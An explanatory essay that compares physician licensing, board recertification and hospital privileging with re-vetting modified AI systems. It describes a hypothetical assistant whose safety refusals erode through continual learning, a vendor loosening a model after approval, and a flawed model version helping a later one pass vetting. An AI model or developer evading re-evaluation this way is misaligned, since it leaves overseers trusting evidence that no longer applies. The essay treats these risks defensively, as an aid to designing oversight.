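# Physician recertification and re-entry as models for re-vetting modified AI systems

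## How physicians are approved, and what counts as a modified AI system

Physicians in the United States must show more than once that they are fit to practice. To keep a specialty certificate, they must complete maintenance of certification (MOC), which the specialty boards now also call continuing certification. Internists can take one long examination every ten years or answer questions spread over five, according to the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM)'s *FAQs*. Re-entry is a physician's return to clinical practice after a long absence. The Federation of State Medical Boards' *Reentry to Practice* (2025) uses more than two years as a working rule for such an absence but allows exceptions.

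A hospital or laboratory approves an AI system for a task, based on tests and perhaps a period of use, and then the maker changes the system. Someone has to decide whether the approval still stands. Re-vetting means making that decision again, using evidence about the changed system. Medical boards and hospitals have made comparable decisions about physicians for decades. Knowing exactly what they approve helps show what their practice can offer.

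### License, certificate, privileges

Most US physicians who work in hospitals hold three separate permissions, each from a different body.

A license is a state's legal permission to practice medicine. The Federation of State Medical Boards' *Guide to Medical Regulation in the United States* explains that every state has a Medical Practice Act, a statute that sets the requirements for a license and gives a medical board the power to enforce them. These boards, which typically include volunteer physicians and members of the public, also investigate complaints and discipline physicians. The Federation calls the license "undifferentiated" because a psychiatrist and a heart surgeon hold the same kind, and neither strictly needs a specialty certificate to get it. The American Medical Association's *Licensing and board certification* describes licensure as a minimum standard of competency for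 diagnosing and treating patients. Physicians usually renew their licenses every one or two years. According to Academic Medicine Blog's *Clarifying the Difference Between Medical Licensure and Board Certification*, they must then show acceptable ethics and practice, no improper conduct and, in most states, some continuing education. A current license is therefore good evidence that a physician met the state's entry requirements and has stayed out of serious trouble, but poor evidence that the physician can perform a specific procedure, such as removing a gallbladder.

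Board certification is a specialty board's statement that a physician has met its standard of knowledge, skill and conduct in its specialty. The American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS) has 24 member boards, which certify physicians in 40 specialties and 89 subspecialties, according to its *A Narrative Review of the Development and Outcomes of ABMS Member Board* (2024). Initial certification covers six competencies, including medical knowledge, procedural skill, communication and professionalism. ABMS's *ABMS Board Certification Goes Above and Beyond* (2025) describes the competencies and puts the number of certified physicians and specialists at more than one million.

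The American Board of Surgery's *Booklet of Information* (2025) states that holding a board certificate is "not meant to imply" competence in the full range of complex procedures that make up general surgery. The board also does not want to designate who may operate. It leaves that decision to local bodies and advises them to consider a surgeon's training, depth of experience, and patient outcomes relative to peers, along with certification status.

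Certification is legally voluntary, but many hospitals require it. In a 2018 survey of hospital credentialing staff, reported by the American Board of Medical Specialties, 71 percent of 850 respondents worked at hospitals that required certification. Only 40 percent said their hospitals required participation in MOC, and more than 40 percent said their hospitals allowed exceptions.

Privileges are a hospital's permission for a named physician to do specific kinds of work there. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, sets the federal rules and described the procedure in a memo to state inspectors (CMS, 2004). The hospital's bylaws list the privileges open to each category of practitioner. An applicant requests some of them, and the medical staff examines evidence on each one, including current work, special training, the quality of specific work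 and patient outcomes. If the applicant is not competent at a listed task, it comes off that person's list. The medical staff then makes a recommendation to the hospital's governing body, which alone can grant privileges.

Two features of this procedure bear on AI. First, a hospital may not infer one ability from another. A practitioner's ability to perform each task must be, in the memo's phrase, "assessed and not assumed", so a license or a board certificate is not enough by itself. *Medicare Conditions of Participation (CoPs) Specific to the Hospital Medical Staff* (2020), compiled by NAMSS, the association of the staff who process these applications, includes a federal guideline on certification. A hospital may require certification and may reject an applicant who lacks only that, but it may not consider certification alone. Second, each privilege is tied to a particular hospital. A hospital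 cannot grant a privilege for a procedure it does not perform, however able the surgeon, because it must also be able to support the procedure.

Privileges also need renewal. The 2004 memo required a new appraisal at least every 24 months. By 2020, according to NAMSS, the federal guideline only recommended that interval. The Joint Commission, a private body, now sets a three-year limit for the hospitals it accredits in its *Reappointment and Re-privileging*.

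An AI approval can be broad, like a medical license, or narrow, like a hospital privilege, and people often confuse the two. A developer's finding that a model is safe enough to release is weak evidence of whether it should write discharge summaries on a particular ward with particular software. Permission for that task on that ward is much closer to a privilege, and a change to the system puts this kind of permission in doubt.

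### What a new version is

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and determine what text the model is likely to produce in response to a given input. Most models follow a sequence that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) summarizes as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A model deployed this way doesn't learn from its users, because its weights don't change after training. The developer may collect feedback, train a new version on it and test that version, but this happens away from users. On this account, a safety evaluation remains valid until the next discrete update. The essay adds that outsiders have little information about how often such updates occur, which makes it hard for a hospital to know whether it still has the model it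 approved.

The account holds for the weights, but a working product contains more than weights. The operator supplies standing instructions that the model receives with each user's request. The product may also give the model tools, such as a search engine or access to patient records. Its safeguards are filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and steps that require a person's approval. A modification is any change to any of these parts after the system is approved. The following examples, one for each kind of change, suppose that a hospital has approved an AI system to draft discharge summaries, which a physician then signs.

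| Kind of change | Effect on the weights | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning: further training of the existing model on a smaller set of data | Adjusts them | The vendor trains the model on 5,000 of the hospital's old summaries, so that drafts follow the house style |
| Retraining: a new training run on fresh or corrected data | Replaces them | The vendor trains the same design again from the start, on data that cover recently approved drugs |
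| Successor: a later model in place of the approved one | Replaces them, or builds on them | The vendor withdraws the model and supplies its next generation under the same product name |
| Instructions | None | An administrator adds a line that limits each summary to one page |
| Tools | None | The system, which could only read the patient record, can now place follow-up orders |
| Safeguards | None | The hospital switches off a filter that held back any draft with a dose missing from the chart |

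Whether the weights have changed is a weak guide to how much the risk has changed. The one-page limit might cause an allergy warning to be left out. The power to place orders turns a drafting error into a treatment error without changing any weights. Fine-tuning on house style may well be harmless, but it does change the weights, and an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that the training which makes a model refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else, with nothing to isolate it. The essay is about models that learn while in use, but its reasoning extends to fine-tuning, because a vendor who adjusts the weights for style is adjusting the only place where the earlier safety training exists.

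Some kinds of change are also easier to reverse than others. An administrator can delete a line of instructions, and a hospital can remove a harmful document from those a model looks up. But according to the essay, nobody knows how to reliably find and repair a harmful pattern inside the weights. A vendor can instead keep the old weights and restore them, so an approved version remains useful as a fallback even after it is replaced.

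The word "version" fits successor models least well, because a successor may start from the approved model's weights or share none of them. A hospital can't tell which from the product name. A fine-tuned model is something like the same doctor after taking a course, while a successor trained from scratch is closer to a newly hired doctor using the old one's name.

Under continual learning, a model's weights change during use, so it has no discrete versions. The Oxford essay imagines a coding assistant that adjusts itself whenever a programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion. Programmers who object to a refusal mostly have legitimate reasons, so the assistant gradually learns to give way when anyone objects. After six months, the test of its refusals no longer describes the model in use. One response in the essay is to limit how far a model may drift from its tested state and to re-evaluate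 it automatically when it passes that limit. The essay also judged, in January 2026, that continual learning at scale had not yet reached frontier models. Discrete versions are the usual case, and they give a reviewer a definite moment to ask questions.

### What version 1's record says about version 2

If version 1 of an AI system has earned permission to do a task, the evidence behind that permission may also be relevant to version 2. Carry-over means counting evidence about an earlier version in favor of a later one, and there are two simple policies for it.

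Full carry-over gives version 2 every permission that version 1 held. It takes no immediate effort and keeps the service running. Medicine sometimes allows something similar. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* (2020) lets a hospital rely on another hospital's privileging decisions for telemedicine instead of repeating the work. But the telemedicine physician is the same person the other hospital examined, while version 2 may differ from what the reviewers examined in ways nobody has looked for. Under full carry-over, patients or users are the first to discover those differences. Unreviewed changes can also accumulate. Ten updates in a row may each look too small to review, and version 11 then works under a permission based entirely on evidence about version 1. A vendor who understood this could submit a cautious version for approval and make it less cautious afterwards.

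Vetting each modified AI system from scratch prevents an untested version from operating on its predecessor's record, but the reviews take time and money. The Joint Commission's *Revised EP for Licensed Practitioner Evaluations* (2023) reports that reappointing a practitioner can often take six months and costs an estimated $600 to $800, and it lists the savings as one benefit of moving from a two-year to a three-year cycle. At that rate, one round of reappointments would cost a hospital with 500 practitioners $300,000 to $400,000. AI systems may need review more often, because people's abilities seldom change as suddenly as an AI system's can.

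Another, less visible drawback of starting from zero after every update is that it discards evidence. Serious failures may be rare, and only a long record can show that they are. If a system completes n independent tasks without a serious failure, a reviewer can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/n. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 tasks without a serious failure. A hospital that starts from zero needs another 3,000 after every update, even one that corrected a single line of the instructions. If each repair triggers a full review, vendors also have a reason to leave a known fault in place or to save up repairs for one large release, which is harder to examine than several small ones.

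These drawbacks may be tolerable either way for a drafting tool, since a physician reads each summary before signing it. They matter more when people trust AI systems to do AI safety research. Such a system might design tests for other models, look for signs of deception in a new one, or propose changes to how the next one is trained. Errors in this work are hard to notice. A flawed test for dangerous behavior can return reassuring results for months, and a developer may release a model because of them. Reviewers would want a long record before letting a system do this work without close checking, and frequent new versions keep the record short.

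Frequent model replacement can leave little or no time for work with full permission. Suppose, using plausible though invented numbers, that a laboratory vets each model from scratch, receives a successor every six months, and retires the old model when the new one arrives. If vetting takes four months, each model works with full permission for two months. If vetting takes eight months, each model is retired before it receives full permission. A hospital physician, by contrast, can go three years between reviews.

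The laboratory could keep using the vetted model after its successor arrives. This preserves the trust the model was granted, but leaves the laboratory with a weaker researcher, which is a bigger drawback if the older model has to check a newer, more capable one. Carrying the approval over in full to the successor would avoid the delay, but it creates a risk in safety research that it doesn't create for the discharge summaries. Version 2 may inherit permission to help vet version 3. A fault introduced in version 2 could then let a faulty version 3 through, even though only version 1's record has been checked.

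## Renewing a certificate: what the boards require and why physicians object

Internists have faced a recurring check since 1990, and ABIM has changed its form several times because they objected. Anyone planning repeat reviews of AI systems can learn from this history which parts of a check people tolerate and which parts they get removed.

### From lifetime certificates to quarterly questions

ABIM began in 1936 with nine physicians, who wrote the test and watched as each candidate questioned and examined a hospital patient. According to an anniversary issue of ABIM's *News and Notes*, there were 27 certified internists after the first examination, and nearly 300,000 physicians hold the board's certification today.

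For more than fifty years the certificates had no expiry date. An internist who passed the examination at 30 could still be certified at 75, however much medicine had changed. From 1990 ABIM issued certificates that lasted ten years, after which the holder had to pass another examination. Older certificates still had no expiry date, and their holders became known as grandfathered physicians.

Under that system, the board learned nothing about a physician between one examination and the next. In 2000 the specialty boards agreed on MOC, which added continuing duties to the examination. The law firm Mintz (2017), summarizing one of the later lawsuits, lists the requirements as a valid license, educational activities, an examination, and work on strategies to improve patient care. The last was a new kind of requirement because it concerned how a physician practiced, not only what the physician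 knew.

In 2014 ABIM began requiring more frequent MOC activity. Physicians now had to earn some MOC points every two years and 100 points every five years, as well as pass the ten-year examination. They also had to complete activities on patient safety and on their patients' views of their care. The board's website began to show whether each physician was meeting the requirements, including grandfathered physicians, who could not lose their certificates but could now be listed as not participating.

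The reaction was so strong that in February 2015 ABIM's president, Richard Baron, wrote to internists that the board had got it wrong. ABIM suspended the practice assessments and has not brought them back. Healio's *'That criticism was justified'* (2024) describes this change and the complaints that followed. After a meeting in May 2026, ABIM (2026) confirmed that it was not reintroducing a requirement for individual physicians to take part in quality improvement, though it would look for ways to recognize those who do. The practice assessments, the part of the program closest to a physician's daily work, were therefore among the first requirements ABIM dropped, and most of what remained tested knowledge or rewarded courses.

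Physicians next objected to the long examination. Many disliked having a certificate depend on one day in a test center, with questions on subjects they had not handled for years. ABIM offered a shorter test every two years from 2018, and in 2022 it introduced the five-year option, which it calls the Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment. The dispute continued, and in 2023 a petition against MOC gathered more than 22,000 signatures, according to Healio.

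In October 2024 ABIM stopped requiring physicians to earn MOC points every two years. Its website had listed the nearly 12,000 physicians who missed that deadline as certified but not participating in MOC. Medical Economics' *ABIM eliminates two-year points requirement for MOC* reports that the board immediately upgraded the status of those who met its other requirements. Furman McDonald, who had just become ABIM's president, said in Healio's *‘We’re listening’* (2025) that the rule "was generating a lot of confusion". Physicians must still earn 100 points every five years.

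### What an internist does now

An internist who enrolled in the longitudinal assessment in January 2022, its first year, receives 600 questions over five years, or 30 each quarter, according to ABIM. She can answer them anywhere with a broadband connection. She has five minutes for each question, plus an extra 30 minutes a year to use on the hard ones. After each answer, she sees the correct answer, the reasoning behind it and references.

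She must open at least 500 of the 600 questions, so she can skip up to 100 during a busy month or a family crisis. Unopened questions expire at the end of their quarter and do not affect her score. ABIM scores the questions she opens, except trial questions it is testing for later use. She sees at most 80 scored questions a year.

Once a physician has opened 500 questions, she may stop, and her score stays where it is. Someone just above the passing score can therefore stop, while someone just below it can keep answering in the hope of moving up. A one-day examination does not offer this choice. It makes passing slightly easier, though the effect is probably small because at most 100 questions remain.

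The assessment is open-book. She may consult any resource she would use in practice except another person, but she may not copy a whole question with its answer choices into an AI tool. ABIM explained at the May meeting that doing so breaches its copyright and code of conduct. McDonald added that the vast majority of physicians use the assessment appropriately. The format is popular because it is convenient, but a rule like this is hard to enforce in people's homes, which makes the results harder to vouch for.

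From the second year she receives quarterly reports that compare her score with the passing score. Her cycle ends on December 31, 2026, and the pass or fail decision follows in February 2027. If she fails, she keeps her certificate for a grace year, and she can stay certified after that only by passing the long examination during the year. If she doesn't pass, ABIM stops listing her as certified. She can regain her certificate by passing the long examination or by completing another five-year cycle, but ABIM lists her as not certified during that cycle.

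She also needs 100 MOC points every five years. She can earn up to 24 a year through the longitudinal assessment, according to Medical Economics, so if she does very well on it, she may need no other points. She can make up any shortfall through courses, hospital teaching sessions, journal reading and quality projects.

ABIM charges an annual fee of $220 for the first certificate and $120 for each additional one. The fee covers the longitudinal assessment. A physician who prefers the long examination every ten years pays another $700 for the test center. Over ten years, one certificate costs $2,200 with the longitudinal assessment and $2,900 with the long examination, before any discount for paying early. In 2019 the annual fee was $160, with a separate charge for the assessment, according to Courthouse News. ABIM does not withdraw a certificate for nonpayment, but it blocks access to the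 assessment questions and to examination registration, so a physician who never pays will eventually miss the assessment requirement.

Most physicians choose the new format, the longitudinal assessment. A mid-2026 issue of ABIM's *News and Notes* reports that 85 percent of those due for assessment in 2026 enrolled in it. About 95,000 certificates were due for an assessment in 2025, and 99 percent met the requirement, more than 84,000 of them through the longitudinal assessment. For those 84,000, meeting the requirement meant taking part. The first five-year cycles do not finish until the end of 2026, so nobody has yet passed or failed one. The strictness of the new standard will start to become clear only in February 2027.

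### A shorter test for surgeons, and no test in Britain

Since 2018, the American Board of Surgery has given general surgeons an open-book assessment of 40 questions every two years, which comes to 200 questions in ten years, compared with ABIM's 1,200. Half of the questions cover principles all surgeons should know, and the surgeon chooses the practice area for the other half. The board also asks for references from senior colleagues at the surgeon's hospital and expects surgeons to take part in a program that tracks outcomes or quality. It therefore still gets some evidence of a surgeon's actual work, which ABIM's suspended assessments were meant to provide for internists.

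Since December 2012, the United Kingdom's national regulator, the General Medical Council, has required every licensed doctor to revalidate, usually every five years, but without an examination. Each year the doctor meets an appraiser, normally another doctor, to discuss their whole practice. The doctor brings records of learning, quality improvement work, significant events and complaints. At least once in the five years, the doctor must also bring structured feedback from patients and colleagues.

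A senior doctor known as the responsible officer, often the hospital's medical director, then makes a recommendation to the Council, which makes the decision. The officer may recommend revalidation, ask for more time to collect evidence, or report that the doctor is not engaging with the process.

| | ABIM longitudinal assessment | American Board of Surgery | UK revalidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the physician may lose | Specialty certificate | Specialty certificate | License to practice |
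| Main evidence | Up to 600 questions | 40 questions, half in a chosen area, plus references | Annual appraisals and a file of evidence from practice |
| Usual interval | Five years | Two years | Five years |
| Who decides | The board | The board | The regulator, on a senior doctor's recommendation |

Revalidation avoids two of the American complaints because it concerns the work a doctor actually does and, being attached to the license, applies to doctors of every age. Its weakness is that the doctor assembles most of the file. In 2004 Janet Smith, the judge who led the inquiry into the murders of many patients by their family doctor, Harold Shipman, objected that the version then planned relied on appraisal and would not truly evaluate a doctor's fitness to practice. A responsible officer who reports a colleague may also leave the hospital short of a doctor, a difficulty that an examination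 board does not have.

### Cost and relevance

The best-known estimate of what MOC costs comes from Sandhu, Dudley and Kazi (2015), in *A Cost Analysis of the American Board of Internal Medicine's Maintenance-of-Certification Program*. They modeled all ABIM-certified physicians in the United States from 2015 to 2024, and added the board's fees to the value of the time physicians would spend on its requirements. The average cost over ten years was $23,607 per physician, with $16,725 for general internists and $40,495 for specialists in blood diseases and cancer. The total was $5.7 billion, including the value of 32.7 million hours of physicians' time.

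Physicians' time made up 90 percent of the cost. The totals work out to about 135 hours per physician over the decade, at roughly $156 an hour. Nobody had measured those hours precisely, and the uncertainty range for the average cost ran from $5,380 to $66,383. The estimate is good evidence that physicians' time costs much more than the fees, but weak evidence of the exact amount.

It also describes a program that no longer exists. Under the longitudinal assessment, a physician who used the full five minutes on every question would spend 100 hours over ten years, worth $15,600 at the same rate. At two minutes a question, the total would be 40 hours and $6,240. These figures leave out studying and any other activities needed for points, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier estimate. They suggest that the burden now depends heavily on how physicians approach the questions. ABIM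 says some physicians may find they need no extra study.

The board also responds to the objection about cost by arguing that the time isn't wasted. It cites a survey in which 95 percent of respondents reported learning from the questions, and 73 percent said the assessment had led to actual or intended changes in patient care. These are physicians' own reports, and an intended change may never be made. Separate studies examine whether recertified physicians have better patient outcomes.

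Physicians with narrow practices object to the content. An oncologist who treats only breast cancer must answer questions about cancers that she refers to colleagues. She sees preparing for them as a distraction from staying current on breast cancer, which is what her patients need. Healio reports that medical societies have made this complaint, as well as individual physicians.

ABIM has responded to physicians' objections by adding options. In 2026 it introduced five focused versions of the longitudinal assessment, including one for oncologists who concentrate on breast cancer and one for gastroenterologists who concentrate on the liver. Each covers the same topics as the general version but has more questions from the chosen area. Cardiologists have another option through the American College of Cardiology, in which they answer 60 questions in two hours each year, on about a fifth of the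 field at a time.

The focused versions only partly meet the objection, but the board has a reason not to narrow them further. A breast cancer specialist who takes one keeps a certificate in all of medical oncology. If she changed jobs, a new hospital could rely on that certificate for patients with other cancers. If the questions matched her practice exactly, the board would have little basis for a certificate that covers the entire specialty.

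### Exempt doctors and voluntary certificates

Younger physicians resent the exemption for grandfathered colleagues. Internists certified before 1990 never have to take another ABIM assessment, but those certified since then do. The youngest grandfathered internists are now mostly in their sixties. The exemption therefore covers the internists furthest from their training, which is odd if reassessment is needed because medical knowledge goes out of date.

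ABIM says it issued those certificates without an end date and can't add one afterwards. It invites their holders to take part in MOC voluntarily, forgives the annual fee if they choose not to be assessed, and shows on its website whether they participate. It recently honored more than 26,000 physicians who had been certified for over 30 years and were participating in MOC. We can't tell from this number how many grandfathered physicians volunteer, because it includes physicians certified between 1990 and 1994, who have to take part to stay certified.

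Most of the litigation stems from the objection that certification is not really voluntary. An internist without a certificate can still hold a license but may struggle to find a hospital post or join an insurer's network. *The American Board of Internal Medicine maintenance of certification lawsuit* (Hudes, 2026) describes a chain in which boards require maintenance, hospitals require certificates and insurers require hospital approval, but nobody takes responsibility for the compulsion. Hudes is a gastroenterologist with long experience of hospital practice. One doctor he describes spends $5,000 on maintenance of certification every five years, but this doctor and the others are invented, so they illustrate the complaint without showing how common it is.

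ABIM replies that hospitals and insurers make their own decisions. The hospital survey described earlier partly supports this, since far fewer hospitals required MOC participation than required certification. But an internist certified after 1990 can't keep her certificate without MOC, so a hospital that requires current certification in effect requires MOC of her, though not of her grandfathered colleagues.

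### What the courts have decided

Physicians have mainly argued that MOC is an illegal tie, in which a seller makes buyers of one product take another as well. They say ABIM uses its control of initial certification to sell MOC. The argument fails if initial certification and MOC are one product.

A Pennsylvania court took that view in a class action filed in 2018 on behalf of about 100,000 physicians. Judge Robert Kelly dismissed the case in September 2019. ABIM (2019) quotes his finding that initial certification and MOC "are part of a single product". The federal appeals court for that region upheld the dismissal in 2021. On this reasoning, a certificate is a continuing statement about a physician, and the board needs some way to check that it is still true.

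An earlier suit made a broader claim against ABMS, the boards' umbrella organization. The Association of American Physicians and Surgeons, which opposes MOC, argued that ABMS and its boards had restrained competition by imposing the program. A federal court dismissed the case in 2017, as Mintz reported, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2021.

In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, ruled that the same association had standing to pursue its First Amendment claims in a case about physicians' public statements, meaning that it had alleged enough harm to bring them. The association had accused ABIM and other boards of threatening to revoke the certificates of physicians who criticized Covid lockdowns, mask mandates and vaccines or spoke about abortion. Hudes's article says that the ruling revived key parts of an antitrust case against MOC, but the court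 record shows that it did not revive a tying claim about MOC.

The revived claims didn't last long either. In *Amended Memorandum Opinion and Order*, Judge Brown (2025) dismissed all claims against ABIM and the obstetrics board with prejudice, so the plaintiffs can't bring them again in that court. The First Amendment restricts government, and Brown held that the boards are private bodies even though states attach great weight to their certificates. Forty states, for instance, offer certified physicians a faster route to a license. Brown rejected the antitrust claim because it concerned the alleged suppression of speech, which is not the kind of harm antitrust law addresses. He also noted that physicians without certificates can still practice legally. The plaintiffs filed a new appeal on October 1, 2025, according to Justia's *Association of American Physicians and Surgeons v. American Board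 of Internal Medicine* (2025).

A case in Illinois has gone better for ABIM's opponents, though it also does not directly concern MOC. Before a trainee can take ABIM's first examination, the director of the training program must attest that the trainee is competent. ABIM requires the director to hold an ABIM certificate and does not accept one from the American Osteopathic Association, which runs a competing certification program for internists. An earlier lawsuit over the policy ended in a settlement under which ABIM continued to accept attestations from certain directors already in post, according to the association's *Announcement regarding ABIM program director policy* (2022).

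The association sued again in December 2025. On July 20, 2026, the court allowed its main claim, that ABIM has unlawfully maintained a monopoly, to proceed. The judge dismissed three other claims, including one for tying, but allowed the plaintiffs to refile them with more detail. This account comes from a plaintiff, in the American Osteopathic Association's *ABIM Lawsuit* (2025), which also notes that the court has not found that ABIM broke the law. The association says the number of internal medicine residency directors who hold only its certificate has fallen by 93 percent since 2015. Both sides must now exchange evidence, which may show how much of that fall the policy caused.

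ABIM had argued that a professional organization can set its own standards without antitrust liability. A month before the ruling, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2026) urged the court to reject any such blanket exemption. It cited a Supreme Court warning that when members of a professional body compete in the market they regulate, their ethical standards may blend with their financial motives in ways that even they find hard to notice. The government's lawyers accepted that private standards can benefit the public if they rest on objective expert judgment and if the procedures keep members with a stake in the outcome from biasing them.

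The suits against MOC itself have so far failed, and the one that survives concerns who may vouch for a new candidate. The courts that dismissed the MOC suits decided only whether the program broke the law, not whether it was a good program.

### A rival board, state laws and the rules for teachers

Some physicians have tried to bypass ABIM instead of suing it. The National Board of Physicians and Surgeons, founded by critics of MOC after the 2014 changes, certifies physicians who were previously certified by an established board. Applicants need an unrestricted license and regular continuing education but do not take another examination. Because the National Board relies on the older boards to examine physicians the first time, it competes with them only for renewal.

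Hospitals and insurers vary in whether they accept the rival board's certificates. In August 2026, Florida's state medical board allowed the rival's members to advertise themselves as specialists. The American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS) objected in its *Statement on the Florida Board of Medicine's Decision* (2026) that Florida had exempted the rival from giving its own initial examination, a requirement that every other recognized body meets. ABMS has a commercial interest because the rival competes with its member boards, but its objection identifies a real difference. The rival's certificate shows that a physician once passed an examination and has continued to take courses, but nobody has recently tested what the physician knows.

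State legislatures have also passed laws against compulsory MOC, starting with Oklahoma in 2016. Under Oklahoma's law, nothing in the state's licensing act requires MOC for a license, a job, payment or hospital privileges, but a hospital with its own MOC rule can argue that the rule doesn't come from that act. Texas went further in 2017 and restricted hospitals and insurers from treating physicians differently because of MOC. A hospital's physicians may still vote to keep an MOC requirement, and many of them will already have borne the cost of MOC.

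Physicians who teach face another pressure. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) approves the programs that train new doctors. A rule quoted in ACGME's *Common Program Requirements Summary and Impact of Interim Requirement Revisions* (2025) requires faculty physicians to have current certification from an established specialty board or an osteopathic board, or qualifications that the council's review committee finds acceptable. A teacher certified only by the new rival therefore needs the committee's approval.

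The rule may change. On September 8, 2026, the council posted for comment a major revision of its requirements, with a proposed start date of July 1, 2028 (ACGME, *Common Program Requirements (Residency)*, 2026). Comments are open until October 23 (ACGME, 2026), so as of early October the revision is undecided and the current rule stands.

### Lessons for anyone who designs a recurring check

The burden of a check is mostly the time it takes, which fees measure poorly. Much of the money a hospital spends on re-vetting an AI system will likewise go to the clinicians who read the outputs and the engineers who prepare the tests. The hospital can limit this burden by asking what decision a bad result on each part of the check would change. ABIM's two-year rule did badly by that standard, because it gave nearly 12,000 physicians an unflattering label that the board could remove overnight without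 learning anything new about them.

Relevance is harder to achieve, because the most informative evidence about a physician's work is also the most laborious to collect. ABIM asked busy physicians to document their own care for its practice assessments, and they refused. This evidence is easier to collect for AI systems, because a hospital can, with little extra work, log every discharge summary a system drafts and every correction a physician makes. A reviewer can then look at a sample of actual work and save artificial tests for situations that rarely occur.

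When a renewal test is narrower, the permission it renews should be narrower too. ABIM lets specialists answer more questions in one area and still keep a certificate for the whole field, which may be tolerable because they once passed a broad examination. That reason does not justify renewing a modified AI system's permission to answer patients' questions when a reviewer has tested it only on discharge summaries.

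Exemptions are easiest to prevent at the start. ABIM could not find a fair way to add an end date to certificates it had already issued, and more than 35 years later it still has two classes of internist. A hospital can avoid this by setting an expiry date in the first approval of every AI system and listing the changes that would end the approval early. Otherwise, the hospital may not be allowed to reassess its oldest systems, which were approved under the weakest standards.

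The remaining problem is that ABIM is paid by the physicians it examines, which critics say encourages it to keep adding requirements. The sums are large enough to take this criticism seriously. If 200,000 physicians each paid the basic annual fee, the board would receive $44 million a year. But the board also has an incentive to be lenient. If it fails too many people, it invites petitions and hostile laws, and it may lose members to a rival with easier terms. Both pressures have been visible since 2014, and the pressure to be lenient has mostly been stronger for the past decade.

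No single internist has much influence over ABIM, because her $220 fee is a tiny part of its income. An AI evaluator may depend on a handful of developers, any of which could switch evaluators after a bad result, so its independence needs more protection than a medical board's. Some safeguards that the Justice Department's lawyers mention for standard-setting bodies would help, such as open procedures, a balance of interests among those who set the standard, and a right of appeal. The evaluator could also publish its passing standard before testing begins and collect its fee whatever the result.

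## Checking whether recertification works

The dispute over MOC is largely about whether it helps patients, and people on both sides often confuse two claims: that examination scores predict how a doctor's patients will fare, and that requiring doctors to recertify improves the care they give. The first can be true even if the second is false, just as a blood pressure reading predicts strokes but helps prevent them only if someone then treats the patient.

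Requiring doctors to recertify could improve care because they might study for the examination or learn from its questions, and those who fail might get help or stop practicing. To find out whether patients benefit, researchers need to compare doctors who had to recertify with similar doctors who did not. ABIM's exemption for grandfathered internists happens to make that comparison possible.

### What changed when internists had to recertify

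An internist who first certified in 1989 never had to take another ABIM examination, while one who certified in 1991 had to meet the new requirement in 2001. The two had nearly the same training and experience, and neither chose which rule applied to them. Researchers call this a natural experiment because the rule divided people almost at random.

*Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (Gray et al., 2014) compared 956 internists who certified in 1991 with 974 who certified in 1989. For the Medicare patients each group treated in 2001 (84,215 and 69,830, respectively), it compared care in 1999–2000, before the requirement took effect, with care in 2002–2005.

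The main outcome was hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented, such as those for uncontrolled diabetes. The yearly rate rose from 37.9 to 61.8 per 1,000 among patients whose internists had to recertify, and from 37.0 to 61.4 among patients of grandfathered internists. The researchers estimated that the two increases differed by 0.1 per 1,000, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.7 fewer admissions to 1.9 more. The requirement probably prevented fewer than two admissions per 1,000 patients a year, if any, or about 3 percent of the later rate.

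Yearly spending per patient, however, grew by $167 less when the internist had to recertify, which is 2.5 percent of the average. Each of those internists had about 88 patients in the sample, so the saving was roughly $14,700 per doctor per year. The estimate described earlier put the cost of a later version of MOC at $23,607 per doctor over ten years. If the requirement caused the saving, it saved several times what it cost. The American Board of Medical Specialties attributes most of the saving to more efficient testing and patient management. But this is a single finding from one pair of year groups, and preventable admissions, the study's measure of quality, did not improve. Other researchers would need to replicate the finding before anyone could use it to argue for MOC.

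The study measured the effect of the requirement, which is what a board needs to know, rather than the effect of completing the program. Many internists who certified in 1991 later let their certificates lapse, so any benefit to those who kept theirs would look smaller when averaged over the whole group. In comments published as *Physician Maintenance of Certification Linked to Decreased Health Care Costs* (2014), the researchers wrote that their results neither supported nor ruled out an effect on quality. That is fair for quality in general, but the confidence interval for preventable admissions is narrow enough to make a large effect unlikely.

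Hayes, Jackson and colleagues (2014), in *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification*, made a simpler comparison at four Veterans Affairs medical centers. They examined a year of care for 68,213 patients, treated by 71 internists whose certificates expired and 34 whose certificates were for life. They found no significant difference between the groups on any of ten measures, including colorectal screening, blood pressure control and aspirin after a heart attack.

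Some of those estimates were much more precise than others. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. The confidence interval was 0.89 to 1.01 for colorectal screening, but 0.57 to 1.9 for beta-blockers after a heart attack, which includes a large difference in either direction. The two groups also barely overlap in age, because ABIM stopped issuing lifetime certificates in 1990. The researchers adjusted for years since certification, but that adjustment is unreliable when the sample has hardly any doctors who were certified around the same time and hold different types of certificate. The study is a weaker test than the Medicare one, though its findings are similar.

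### Doctors who chose to keep their certificates

A third study, often cited alongside these two, is not a natural experiment. *Associations Between American Board of Internal Medicine Maintenance of Certification Status* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2018) covers 1,260 internists who all certified in 1991 and so all faced the requirement. By 2012, 786 had kept their certificates and 474 had not. The study compared how often the two groups' 85,931 Medicare patients received the routine tests in a standard set of quality measures.

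| Share of eligible patients who received the care | Doctor kept certificate | Doctor did not | Adjusted difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes: blood sugar test (HbA1c) twice a year | 58.4% | 54.4% | 4.2 |
| Diabetes: yearly cholesterol test | 83.1% | 80.5% | 2.3 |
| Diabetes: all three standards | 46.0% | 41.6% | 3.1 |
| Coronary heart disease: cholesterol test | 79.4% | 77.4% | 1.7 |
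| Mammogram every two years | 72.0% | 67.8% | 4.6 |

The remaining diabetes standard, an eye examination every two years, showed no significant difference.

These doctors chose whether to keep their certificates. Those who kept one for twenty years may be more organized than those who let it lapse, or may work for employers that require it and may also send patients mammogram reminders. Either way, their patients would receive more tests even if MOC taught the doctors nothing. The researchers listed this problem, called confounding, among the study's limits, and added that they couldn't judge whether the differences mattered clinically.

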